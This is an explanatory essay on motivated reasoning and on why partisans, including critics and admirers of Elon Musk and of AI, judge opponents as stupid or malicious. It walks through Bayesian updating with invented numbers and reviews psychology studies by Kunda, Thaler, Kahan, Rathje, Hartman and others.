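# Motivated reasoning and the treatment of opponents as stupid or malicious in judgements of AI and its critics

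## What is motivated reasoning, and how does it bear on the way we see opponents?

Motivated reasoning is handling evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. Psychologists have studied it for decades, on subjects including health scares, capital punishment and people's opinions of themselves. It also affects how people judge those they disagree with, since it is rather comfortable to believe that an opponent is stupid or dishonest. Disputes about artificial intelligence are full of such judgements. People disagree about whether the heads of technology companies are competent and honest, what their machines can do, and whether anyone should listen to people who doubt or fear those machines.

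Suppose a man has disliked Elon Musk for fifteen years. When SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had more satellites in orbit than everyone else combined, he called Musk an idiot living off government contracts. When Tesla came to dominate the American market for electric cars, he called Musk an idiot who had got lucky. In 2026 SpaceX went public in the largest flotation in history, according to The Week's *Elon Musk* (2026), and he called Musk an idiot who knew how to sell.

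This heckler is fictional, but the economics writer Noah Smith described many like him in early 2025, in Noahpinion's *Only fools think Elon is incompetent*. By Smith's account, people on social media had called Musk an idiot and a fraud "at every turn" for more than a decade and kept predicting the collapse of his companies. Smith admits that Musk broke some promises, but says he repeatedly proved the hecklers wrong, and that they then credited his success to luck, hucksterism and government help. Each of these explanations is a *supporting belief*, a further belief that lets a person keep a main belief when results go against it. Supporting beliefs can be reasonable, since some people do get lucky, but the heckler's are suspicious because he considers luck only when Musk wins.

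### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Most research on motivated reasoning still starts from a distinction that the psychologist Ziva Kunda drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of the experiments. A person with an *accuracy goal* wants the true answer, whatever it turns out to be, while a person with a *directional goal* wants a particular answer.

Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling people that they will have to justify their judgement to others. People then work harder and usually judge more accurately. In a 1985 experiment by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify themselves were less quick to infer someone's character from behaviour that the person had little choice about. They judged as firmly as everyone else when the person had chosen freely, so general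 caution does not explain the difference. Telling people that they would have to justify themselves helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Bias enters as they search their memory for material. They remember some facts and rules of inference and overlook others, and sometimes combine what they remember into a new theory. They do not notice that a different wish would have led them to different memories, so they feel they are being objective.

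An experiment that Kunda ran with William Klein shows that motivated reasoning can bias how we see an opponent, but only within limits. Subjects who expected to play a history trivia game first saw a sample of another player's answers, all of them correct. Some thought this player would be their partner, others their opponent. Those who expected an opponent rated him as worse at history. They also thought that the average student was better at such questions and that luck played a larger part in the game, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. Yet even they rated him above average. Klein and Kunda assigned the roles at random, so the two groups had no reason to differ except in what they wanted to be true. Kunda reports the direction of the differences but not their size, so the study is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large.

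The heckler has more room for interpretation than those students did. A quiz score is hard to dispute, but a rocket company's success has dozens of causes, and "intelligent" can mean several things. Kunda cites work by David Dunning and colleagues in which people flattered themselves more on vague traits than on clear ones, and less once the experimenters defined the vague trait. The same vagueness seems likely to help people who want to disparage someone else.

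Thomas Gilovich found something similar in sports fans in 1983. When someone reminded fans of a losing team of a fluke in the game, their faith in the team recovered. Without a fluke to point to, they lost some of that faith. Kunda cautions that the two sets of fans may have held different beliefs about the teams all along, which could explain the result without motivated reasoning.

Kunda suggested that when a wish biases a search that seems fair to the searcher, it may do so only by determining which question they ask. People who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. In a 1979 study by Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor, people read an account of a woman's behaviour and later judged her suitability for a job. Those who considered her for a job that called for an extravert recalled more extraverted behaviour, and those who considered her for an introvert's job recalled more introverted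 behaviour. So someone who asks "Is Musk an idiot?" will tend to remember the missed deadlines, while someone who asks "Is Musk a genius?" will tend to remember the rockets. Kunda left open whether motives do more than this, such as making a person keep asking hostile questions until one yields a damaging answer.

Thirty-five years later, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still build on her distinction but refine it. They treat the two goals as separate, so that someone may badly want both to be right and to reach a certain answer. They keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal outweighs the goal of being right. They suspect that it is strongest where a belief is part of a person's identity, though they want more research on that. They also consider it an open problem how to tell whether a given bias comes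 from a motive at all.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say that the heckler handles evidence badly, one needs some idea of what handling it well would be. The usual standard is *Bayesian updating*, which means changing a belief in proportion to how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than another does. In odds form the rule is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

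The prior odds are how strongly one favoured a hypothesis over its rival before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly one should favour it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is true.

Suppose the heckler thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that Musk is an able builder of companies, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that an able leader succeeds at a big venture 60% of the time and an inept one 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If a venture then succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, and the new odds are 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of about 43%. The heckler can still reasonably think that Musk is probably inept, but he should be less sure of it than before.

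If the venture fails instead, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, or 1/2. The odds drop to 1 to 8, about 11%.

"He was lucky" means that an inept leader would have succeeded about as often as an able one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. That could be true. But if able and inept leaders succeed equally often, they also fail equally often, so failures have a likelihood ratio of 1 too and are not evidence against Musk. The heckler counts successes at 1 but failures at 1/2. After one of each, he puts the chance that Musk is able at 11%, while the original numbers would put it at 27% (odds of 1/4 × 3 × 1/2 = 3/8). No run of results could ever raise his opinion. An admirer who counts every success at 3 and blames every failure on the regulators makes the same mistake in Musk's favour.

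Two honest people can still disagree about the prior and the likelihoods, because Bayes' rule supplies neither. But it does rule out choosing the likelihood ratio after seeing which way the evidence points.

### How people explain other people

The heckler's view of Musk is also an *attribution*, the psychologists' term for assigning a cause to someone's behaviour. A *stupidity attribution* explains a person's view or act by a lack of intelligence, reason or knowledge. A *malice attribution* explains it by bad motives, including greed and dishonesty. A common malice attribution in arguments about technology is that a company asks for regulation because it hopes for *regulatory capture*, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. People switch between the two kinds of attribution quite easily. One person who replied to Smith's post granted that competence and intelligence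 were not the issue, then said the real problem was Musk's "absolute maliciousness". Either kind of attribution may be correct.

The best-known mistake in this area is the *fundamental attribution error*, which is explaining other people's behaviour too much by their character and too little by their situation. Lee Ross, a social psychologist at Stanford, coined the phrase in 1977. In the stock example, a stranger cuts into a queue and everyone assumes he is a jerk, but he is about to miss a flight to see a dying relative.

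By itself, the error does not fit the heckler. If people put too much weight on character, they should give Musk's character too much credit for SpaceX. But the journalist Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Ode to a world-saving idea*, reports that later research found the tendency reverses in two cases. People attribute a rival's good acts to his situation, and they do the same with a friend's bad acts. Building a successful company is not quite a good deed, so applying this to the heckler stretches Wright's point a little, but Klein and Kunda's quiz players did much the same when they emphasized luck. Wright quotes the social scientist Herbert Kelman on how this pattern keeps nations from changing their image of an enemy. They see hostile acts as confirming the image and conciliatory ones as tactics or weakness, so nothing the enemy does requires them to revise it.

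In 2019 Rick Brenner, a consultant who writes the newsletter Point Lookout, gave the name "stupidity attribution error" to judging opponents stupid, which he describes as a special case of the fundamental attribution error. In his example, Jordan proposes an elegant solution at a meeting. Her colleagues struggle with it for almost an hour and then set it aside, and she decides that they are idiots, when in fact many of them lack the background to follow her. Brenner also gives a useful list of other things that can look like stupidity, such as ignorance, misinformation, a compulsion such as prejudice, or a boss who has secretly told someone to vote no. He offers no data on how often people make the mistake, though, and "error" is right only where the attribution is false. His notion of stupidity is also narrower than the one in "stupidity attribution", since he means slow-wittedness and treats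 missing knowledge as a separate matter.

Ross came to think that he had applied the word "fundamental" to the wrong error. In a late essay, *From the Fundamental Attribution Error to the Truly Fundamental Attribution Error*, he reserves it for the illusion that one is more objective than other people. This is close to what psychologists call *naive realism*, the assumption that one sees things as they are, so that those who disagree must be ignorant, irrational or biased. Daily Nous' *Lessons on Disagreement from a Psychologist of Human Error* gives Ross's account of how this reasoning proceeds. People assume that they see the matter as it is, so reasonable people will agree with them. If some do not, they expect to persuade them by explaining the facts. If that fails, they conclude that something must be wrong with those who still disagree.

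A person with nothing at stake could follow that chain and end up calling his neighbour a fool, so calling someone stupid is not by itself a sign of motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning is also hard to notice in oneself, because people readily see bias in others and deny it in themselves, as Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*. Ross offered himself as an example. He lets athletes who kneel during the national anthem say what their gesture means, but he does not extend the same courtesy to protesters whose politics he dislikes.

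*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) compared how far partisans differed with how far they thought they differed, first on abortion and then on a racially charged incident at Howard Beach in New York. It found many real differences, but the partisans overestimated the gap far more often than they underestimated it.

Smith's own post explains his opponents' view by their failings. He calls the hecklers fools in his title (meaning unwise, he explains, not low in IQ) and attributes their view to class resentment and a need for comfort. He offers little support for this explanation beyond its plausibility, though he may well be right about many of them.

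### Is he wrong, why is he wrong, and how able is he?

The heckler treats three questions as one: whether the opponent is wrong, why he is wrong if he is, and how able he is. Answering any one of them settles very little about the others.

Altus (2026), in *Famed permabear warns SpaceX IPO could be laughed at in 50 years*, reports that Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, called the $75 billion IPO the "craziest" in history. His claim is about the price. Someone could agree that investors are overpaying and still think Musk brilliant, since persuading the public to do so on that scale takes some skill.

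Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent doubter of AI companies' claims, separates the questions more deliberately. In *is elon musk dumb*, he grants that Musk would do well on an IQ test and probably learns faster than most people, but complains that Musk has lately done a lot of dumb things, such as the careless cuts to Ebola programmes during his drive to remake the US civil service. Smith considers that drive destructive and Musk possibly the most capable man in America, and the combination alarms him. He adds that a talent for building organisations and finding good engineers is different from whatever an IQ test measures.

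The question of why someone is wrong is the hardest of the three to answer, because we cannot see most of the evidence, and stupidity and malice are only two of the possible explanations. Hanlon's razor, the advice not to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains, covers only those two. It leaves out the rest of Brenner's list, as well as the possibility that the opponent wants something different or is not wrong.

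The same questions apply to critics of AI, who include two groups that often strongly dislike each other. An *AI sceptic* doubts that AI is as capable or as useful as its makers say. An *AI-risk advocate* warns that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. The sceptic may think the risk advocate has believed the companies' advertising, while the risk advocate may think the sceptic hasn't tried the latest models. Some people are hard to place. Musk, for example, has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, but he also founded a company, xAI, to build it.

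## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from honest disagreement?

When an AI sceptic and an AI-risk advocate read the same report and disagree more afterwards, each will probably think the other read it with a closed mind. Either or both may be right. But two people who want only the truth can also disagree about a report, and many studies of motivated reasoning would not distinguish such disagreement from motivated reasoning.

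In the United States, Democrats tend to believe that human activity is a main cause of climate change, and Republicans are much less likely to. A popular explanation is that Republicans reject the science because it contradicts what they already believe. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, the political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2018) reply that Republicans may instead find the scientists less credible.

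### Two honest readers of one study

In their model a belief consists of a best guess and a degree of uncertainty about it. When people get new information they move their guess towards it, and they move further if they are unsure of the guess or confident in the information:

new guess = old guess + w × (reported figure − old guess)

Here w is the weight they give the report, between 0 and 1. It equals a² / (a² + b²), where a is how far off they expect their own guess to be and b is how far off they expect the report to be.

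Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben both guess that humans have caused 50% of recent warming, and both expect to be off by about 20 points. A new study puts the figure at 90%. Anna trusts climate scientists and expects such a study to be off by 10 points, so she gives it a weight of 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, and moves to 82%. Ben thinks the field's methods are shaky and expects the study to be off by 40 points, so he gives it a weight of 400/(400 + 1600), or 0.2, and moves to 58%. The same study leaves them 24 points apart, though neither wanted a particular answer.

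Carl also starts at 50%, but he opposes climate regulation and would like the figure to be low. He normally trusts scientists as much as Anna does, but when he sees 90%, he looks for faults until he expects the study to be off by 40 points. He ends at 58%, the same as Ben. Druckman and McGrath call this the *observational equivalence problem*. Ben and Carl started with the same belief, read the same study and gave the same answer afterwards, so none of this distinguishes the honest doubter from the motivated one. Telling them apart would require showing them an equally good study with the opposite result. If the result had been 10%, Ben would have doubted it just as much and moved to 42%, while Carl would have welcomed it and dropped to 18%.

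The problem affects several kinds of evidence that look damning. People who are sure that the planet is warming later choose less conservative media, which could mean they are avoiding unwelcome news or choosing outlets they think are reliable. In one experiment, Republicans read messages in favour of government action on climate change. None of the eight versions raised their support, and three lowered it. Even moving away from an argument can be reasonable, because if you think a speaker knows the subject and wants the opposite of what you want, his recommendation is a reason to do the reverse.

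Believing that an opponent is malicious changes how much weight a person should give to what the opponent says. Someone who sincerely believes that a company's researchers slant their results is right, given that belief, to discount those results. But his motives may have shaped that belief years earlier, when he decided whom to trust, and every later judgement could then look perfectly Bayesian.

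People who want the truth can still end up with false beliefs. Druckman and McGrath cite an experiment by Sander van der Linden in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory influenced both liberals and conservatives, so someone's false belief is weak evidence of their motive.

They conclude that climate researchers have little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning, not that it is rare. They single out an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues as a rare attempt to vary people's goals. Participants read about an energy law, and some also learned that Democrats or Republicans had endorsed it. Participants who were told to justify their view of the law ignored the endorsements. Without that instruction, people supported the law if their own party had endorsed it and opposed the same law if the other party had. This is close to the evidence one would want, although some participants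 had to justify their party loyalty instead, which may have encouraged them to support their side whatever they really thought.

### Thaler's experiment

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2022) asked people for a judgement on which an honest person has no reason to lean either way, whatever their politics and whoever they trust.

One of Thaler's questions concerned crime under Barack Obama. In 2008 there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans, and subjects had to guess the rate in 2016. Thaler asked for the *median* of their beliefs, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A Republican might answer 60.

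A computer then picked one of two sources at random, either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. The source sent a message that the answer was higher or lower than the subject's guess, and the subject did not know which source had sent it. Subjects then rated the chance that the message came from True News, from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus, and under the scoring rule they did best by giving their real opinion.

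Suppose the message to our Republican is that the answer is higher than 60. By her own account, the answer has an even chance of being above 60. So:

P("higher" | True News) = P(answer above 60) = 1/2

P("higher" | Fake News) = P(answer below 60) = 1/2

The messages "higher" and "lower" both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither should change a Bayesian's opinion of the source. A Republican might enjoy hearing that crime rose under Obama, but that gives her no reason to trust the source more.

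The design depends on using each person's median guess. If Thaler had asked everyone about a fixed number, such as 54, a Republican who was 90% sure that the rate had risen above it would have been right to treat "higher" as 90% likely to come from True News and "lower" as only 10% likely. A Democrat with the opposite belief would have been right to do the reverse, and the two would have trusted different messages for good reasons. The design also rules out ordinary stubbornness as an explanation, because someone who gives all evidence too little weight has nothing to underweight when the evidence is worth nothing.

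Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Of the 987 subjects who finished and passed his checks for attention and comprehension, 627 preferred the Democrats and 270 the Republicans. He left the other 90 out of most analyses. The nine political topics were crime, upward mobility, racial discrimination, girls' and boys' maths results, refugees, climate change, gun laws, the party loyalties of journalists, and whether Democrats or Republicans did better on the quiz. He also asked neutral questions, such as one about the latitude of the centre of the United States.

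People thought a message favouring their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than a message against it, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between, so people seem to have trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. Thaler registered his predictions in advance and found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

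Nine points is a moderate effect. The average rating was about 57%, which puts welcome messages near 62% and unwelcome ones near 53%. By a rough calculation, these averages match the ratings of a Bayesian who gave each welcome message a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and each unwelcome one a ratio of 1/1.2, when the correct value was 1. The fictional Musk heckler, who marked a success down from 3 to 1, distorted the evidence far more. Small distortions can still add up if they always point the same way. On political topics, subjects trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, because their guesses already tended to be wrong in the direction they liked and false messages pushed them further that way.

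The main threat to the result is that people's stated guesses may not have been their real medians. If Republicans gave a hasty guess and then thought of more reasons for a high murder rate on the second page, a message saying the rate was higher would seem more credible to them even if they had no special trust in welcome news. Thaler notes that people spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 seconds against 14.8), which is some evidence against this. He also considers whether they were merely cheering for their party. Half of the subjects could revise their guess after the message, and they followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones. Thaler takes this as a sign that they believed the welcome messages, but it is weaker evidence, since someone who cheers on one question may well cheer on the next.

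### Are better reasoners more biased?

On many political questions in the United States, including climate change and fracking, the sharpest disagreement is between the most educated or numerate members of each party. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has been the best-known defender of the explanation that clever people are better at finding reasons, including reasons for what their side believes.

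Kahan's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* argues that the right test for motivated reasoning is to give everyone the same evidence and change only what it would mean for their side. If this changes the likelihood ratio they assign to the evidence, they are engaging in motivated reasoning. Kahan says it isn't enough to show that people fail to change their minds, because they may have given the contrary evidence its full weight and still have stronger reasons on the other side, or they may already have known about it. Comparing how liberals and conservatives respond to different pieces of unwelcome evidence doesn't work either, since one piece may be stronger than the other.

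His 2013 experiment used this design. Americans took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and then judged whether it was a valid test of open-mindedness. Before judging it, some read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others read that climate sceptics do. People on the left thought the test more valid if they had read the first claim, and people on the right if they had read the second. This split was widest among those who had scored best on the test.

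Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, object that this method changes two things at once. The claim that climate sceptics are the open-minded ones flatters a conservative, but it also fits what he already thinks about sceptics. People look harder at claims that clash with their beliefs even when politics is not involved. Tappin and colleagues also doubt that opinions of evidence are the right thing to measure. They cite an earlier experiment by Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking coffee to a disease, yet substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

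They measured people's beliefs before and after new evidence and compared the changes with what Bayes' rule requires. In their first study, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true, for example that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three, and later they rated the statements again. A TRUE signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a person who began at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, should end at 3 to 1, which is 75%. If she says 80%, she has moved 5 points too far.

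People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. The correlation between score and error was modest (−0.20), and it was weaker (−0.06) and not statistically significant when the researchers measured error as a ratio. High scorers responded more than low scorers to signals that suited their party and less to signals that didn't, which resembles Kahan's effect. But low scorers leaned slightly the other way, overreacting to bad news for their party and underreacting to good news, and high scorers mostly avoided this bias. A second study of 1,004 people, who had to estimate the signals' reliability themselves, gave similar results.

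It is quite possible that Kahan is right about long arguments over guns and that his critics are right about simple signals on less heated questions. In the second study, the Bayesian answer depended on each person's own estimate of how reliable the signals were, so bias in that estimate would not have counted as an error. Kahan thinks that bias enters there, when people decide how much a piece of evidence is worth. The first study tests this better because it fixed the reliability for everyone. However, a one-word verdict contains no argument for a clever partisan to pick apart. Tappin and colleagues also avoided the most entrenched issues, such as gun control, where they say cleverness may do harm.

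*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, April 2026), a larger study, offers some support for this mixed answer. It quizzed 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK on 16 difficult questions, each with two possible answers. Most were about immigration, climate change, inequality and a topic labelled science, which mixes public health with controversies such as 5G and water fluoridation. Within each political topic, half the correct answers suited one side and half suited the other. Separate opinion questions identified which way each person leaned. The researchers measured ability by level of education and by pattern puzzles from a standard intelligence test.

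The average score was 50.5%, about what tossing a coin would give. People got 40.5% right when the correct answer went against their views, and did 18 points better when it suited them. Ability helped in both cases, so it did not clearly shrink the gap over the whole quiz. In science, each step up a five-step scale of education widened the gap by about 4 points, while in immigration each step narrowed it by about 4.5. The researchers attribute the science result to people of higher ability holding stronger opinions on the topic, perhaps because those opinions are part of how they see themselves.

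They also propose that motivated reasoning grows with difficulty, because working out the truth takes effort and people fall back on what they would like to be true when the effort is too great. Angelucci and Prat had estimated the effect at only about 2 points using a much easier news quiz, while Cefala and colleagues got 17 to 21 points from a closely similar model. The quizzes also differed in country and much else, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, motivated reasoning should be common on questions that nobody can yet check, such as how capable AI will be in ten years.

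But the 18 points cannot all count as motivated reasoning in Druckman and McGrath's sense. One question was whether Muslims make up more than 20% of the UK's population (they do not). An opponent of immigration might say yes because he wants to, or because the news he reads has honestly given him that impression. Cefala and colleagues allow for both in their theory and do not try to estimate how much each contributes.

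In a second round, respondents saw their earlier answers beside a report that was right 75% of the time, and could change their minds. If someone's answer had an even chance of being right and the report disagreed with it, she should then give it only a 25% chance. Yet people switched in just 31% of such cases. They were 3.6 percentage points less likely to switch when their old answer suited their politics, which is a small effect compared with their general reluctance to change any answer. Overconfidence explains some of that reluctance. Even the 3.6-point gap might partly reflect honest disagreement, since people may have been more confident in answers that fitted their view of the world.

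### Do people believe what they say?

A survey answer may reflect neither honest nor motivated belief, because the person giving it may not believe it. A Democrat who marks an embarrassing story about Trump as true may just be showing support for her side. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016) defines motivated reasoning as unconscious, so a person who knowingly gives a false answer is not engaging in it.

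One way to tell them apart is to pay people for being right. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged 16 headlines that had circulated online. Half were true and half false, and half of each kind appealed more to Democrats and the rest more to Republicans. Some people could earn up to a dollar for judging the headlines correctly. In the first experiment, the gap between how many congenial and uncongenial headlines people accepted was 31% smaller in the paid group, and across all four experiments it was about 30% smaller.

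Nearly all of the effect of payment came from true headlines that favoured the other party. In the first experiment, unpaid people accepted 38% of these headlines and paid people accepted 52%. Payment had no clear effect on belief in false headlines, so it made people fairer to their opponents but not noticeably warier of falsehoods that favoured their own side.

Paying people a dollar gives them no new facts, so at least part of the partisan gap must come from motives, though it is less clear which ones. Payment may have stopped people cheering for their party, or it may have made them care more about accuracy, so that they thought harder and changed their minds (they did spend slightly longer on each headline). They might also have guessed what the fact-checkers would say. The fourth experiment makes it unlikely that such guessing fully explains the effect of payment, because one group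 received no money and only read a short text on the value of accuracy, with a promise of feedback. That group accepted 44% of the true headlines that favoured the other party, compared with 35% in the group that got neither text nor money and 49% in the paid group.

The other 70% of the gap may have remained because a dollar was too little or because people already knew the stories. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested both possibilities with 1,344 liberals and conservatives. They wrote 20 statements based on little-known social science findings and reversed half of them, so that almost nobody could have seen the claims before. With a gain or loss of 10 cents per answer, the partisan gap shrank by about a third. With $1.50 per answer, it shrank by only about a fifth, but the two figures are not strictly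 comparable because the second group came from a different website. The remaining bias cost the better-paid participants $7.20 each on average.

In a third study, people could mark any statement false without penalty, and in one version they lost three times as much for accepting a false statement as they gained for accepting a true one. People who were only guessing along party lines should have marked more statements false. The partisan gap persisted, so participants seem to have believed their answers with some confidence.

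Cheering therefore explains part of the partisan gap, but these figures suggest that most of the gap is sincere. Sincerity does not show that the gap comes from motivated reasoning, since Ben and Carl were both sincere. A liberal who has read many studies pointing one way can reasonably expect an unfamiliar study to point the same way, and so can a conservative who has read different ones. The 30% figure also may not apply to people who call Musk an idiot online, where nobody pays them to be accurate and an insult may win approval from friends. In Rathje's second experiment, people became worse at telling true headlines from false ones when researchers paid them to identify headlines their own party would like.

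### What a study has to show

A result should count as evidence of motivated reasoning only if it meets four conditions.

1. Both sides judged the same evidence, or evidence of equal strength.
2. The researchers changed what people wanted to be true and nothing else, or they set a question on which prior beliefs and trust in sources gave no reason to lean either way.
3. The error leaned towards the conclusion people wanted. Someone who ignores all new evidence is stubborn, which is a different fault.
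4. People had some reason to state what they really believed, such as money or a later choice that depended on it.

The second condition is the hardest. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that most scholars now agree that a test must vary the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly. Thaler met the condition by removing the honest reasons instead. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, take another approach, using ballot propositions and real political endorsements. A Bayesian multiplies likelihood ratios, so the order in which she learns things should not affect her conclusion. If people who learn of an endorsement early reach a different conclusion from those who learn of it late, the endorsement may have changed how they handled everything after it. Researchers would still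 need to rule out forgetting, which can also make order matter.

A survey fails the second condition if it shows only that two camps rate the same report differently. The camps may well be biased, but that difference alone doesn't show it.

Nobody can run these experiments on a particular critic or chief executive, but one can look for Carl's habit of trusting a source only while it agrees with him. If someone cites a newspaper whenever it reports a Tesla recall but calls it a mouthpiece when it reports a successful rocket launch, that is some evidence of a motive. A single switch is weak evidence, because the person may have good reason to think the paper is better on cars than on rockets. Ten years of switches that all favour the same conclusion would be much harder to explain that way.

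## Do people see their opponents as stupid, as malicious, or as both?

People can have contempt for an opponent's intelligence or morals. The difference matters because patient explanation might help someone who is confused but not someone who is lying. Charles Krauthammer, an American newspaper columnist, thought that conservatives see liberals as stupid and liberals see conservatives as evil.

Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, tested Krauthammer's remark that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. In four studies of 1,660 Americans, both camps rated the other as more stupid than evil, so Krauthammer was right about conservatives but wrong about liberals.

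### Twelve insults

In the first study, 304 liberals and 177 conservatives on Mechanical Turk rated how many members of each camp fitted 12 unflattering descriptions, on a scale from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). Six descriptions concerned unintelligence, such as "illogical", "not smart" and "can't be reasoned with", and six concerned immorality, such as "have bad intentions" and "willing to harm others".

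People rated their opponents 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality, and their own side 2.75 and 2.46. They rated both sides as more unintelligent than immoral, but the gap was much wider for opponents. They also rated opponents as more immoral than their own side, by 1.2 points.

Someone who dislikes a group may agree with any negative word about it, in which case a higher score for one list of negative words than for another would mean little. The researchers checked this with factor analysis, which shows whether answers rise and fall together as one set or as several. For opponents, two sets (stupid and evil) fitted the answers clearly better than one. For people's own side, a single set of general criticism fitted almost as well as two.

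The second study concerned a real vote in November 2018, when North Carolinians voted on six amendments to their state constitution, including one requiring voters to show photo ID. Three weeks later, 209 liberals and 161 conservatives in the state learned that conservatives had generally approved all six and liberals had generally rejected them. The participants then used the 12 descriptions to explain why so many people on each side had voted as they did.

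In the third study, 312 Democrats and 321 Republicans from a nationwide sample rated the average member of each party. In the fourth, 96 Democrats and 80 Republicans rated the parties and also guessed how the average member of each party would rate them. The average scores were as follows.

| Study | Opponents: unintelligent | Opponents: immoral | Own side: unintelligent | Own side: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
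| 1. Liberals and conservatives in general | 4.44 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| 2. North Carolina vote | 4.18 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| 3. Nationwide sample | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 4. Own ratings and guesses | 4.87 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

People rated their opponents as more stupid than evil every time, including in May 2020, when the researchers asked 329 people about the two parties' reactions to the pandemic. The gap was smallest, at 0.37 points, in the one sample meant to represent the country, but that sample was flawed. Of the 1,350 people who began, the researchers dropped 501 for failing attention checks and another 216 who called themselves independents, and two thirds of those left were women. Democrats in this study rated Republicans about half a point more harshly than Republicans rated them, on both stupidity and evil.

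In the fourth study, people guessed correctly that Republicans see Democrats as more stupid than evil. Democrats also guessed correctly about their own party's view of Republicans, but Republicans thought that Democrats considered them equally stupid and evil. Participants expected the ratings to be nastier than they were. PsyPost's *People tend to exaggerate the immorality of their political opponents* similarly describes research in which many Americans overestimated their opponents' tolerance of basic moral wrongs.

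In an interview for PsyPost's *Democrats and Republicans see each other as more stupid than evil*, Rachel Hartman warned against reading too much into that finding. She said that dismissing people as unintelligent, misinformed or brainwashed seems demeaning too, so it may not be kinder than thinking them evil.

### Is "can't be reasoned with" an insult to someone's intelligence?

Two of the six unintelligence items also fit intelligent people. Many clever people can't be reasoned with, and "don't appreciate facts" could describe someone who is able to follow an argument but would rather not. These two items may measure how stubborn people think their opponents are, and stubbornness is somewhere between a fault of intellect and a fault of character.

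Pew Research Center's *As Partisan Hostility Grows, Signs of Frustration With the Two-Party System* reports a 2022 poll in which 83% of Democrats said Republicans were more closed-minded than other Americans, and 69% of Republicans said the same of Democrats. Only about half of each party called the other more unintelligent. If people in Hartman's studies reacted to "can't be reasoned with" as poll respondents did to "closed-minded", that item will have raised the unintelligence score, but the averages combine all six items, so we can't tell by how much.

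The two lists may also differ in how serious their accusations are. Calling people irrational is a milder charge than saying they are willing to harm others. Hartman and colleagues considered the opposite possibility, that their unintelligence items were the harsher ones, and replied that people would then not have rated their own side as more unintelligent than immoral. Their reply doesn't rule out that the unintelligence items were milder, because people apply mild criticism more readily to everybody, including their own side, and the table shows that pattern.

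Mild wording less easily explains why the gap was wider for opponents than for people's own side in all four studies. People might rate their own side so near the bottom of the scale that there is little room for a gap, but in the first study fewer than 12% gave their own side the lowest possible score, and the difference still appeared. The studies are therefore good evidence that people doubt their opponents' reasoning more than their morals when the question is put in these words, but weaker evidence that people think their opponents are unintelligent.

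### Polls that disagree

In a survey of 9,895 adults by Pew Research Center (2019), 55% of Republicans said that Democrats were more immoral than other Americans, and 47% of Democrats said the same of Republicans. Fewer called the other party more unintelligent (36% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats). By 2022, the shares had risen to 72% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats for "more immoral", and to 51% and 52% for "more unintelligent".

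Hartman and colleagues suspect that Pew's wording explains the difference, because it is unclear whom people have in mind as "other Americans" when about half of those are the opponents in question. Someone who thinks that most Americans are ignorant, for instance, may see no reason to single out the other party. Pew also counted how many people hold a view, while Hartman's scores combine how many hold it with how strongly. And Pew offered the single blunt word "unintelligent", which leaves out the opponent who is bright but irrational. (The two majorities in Pew's 2022 poll can hardly both be right, by the way. If Democrats and Republicans are both less moral than the average American, independents must be remarkably virtuous.)

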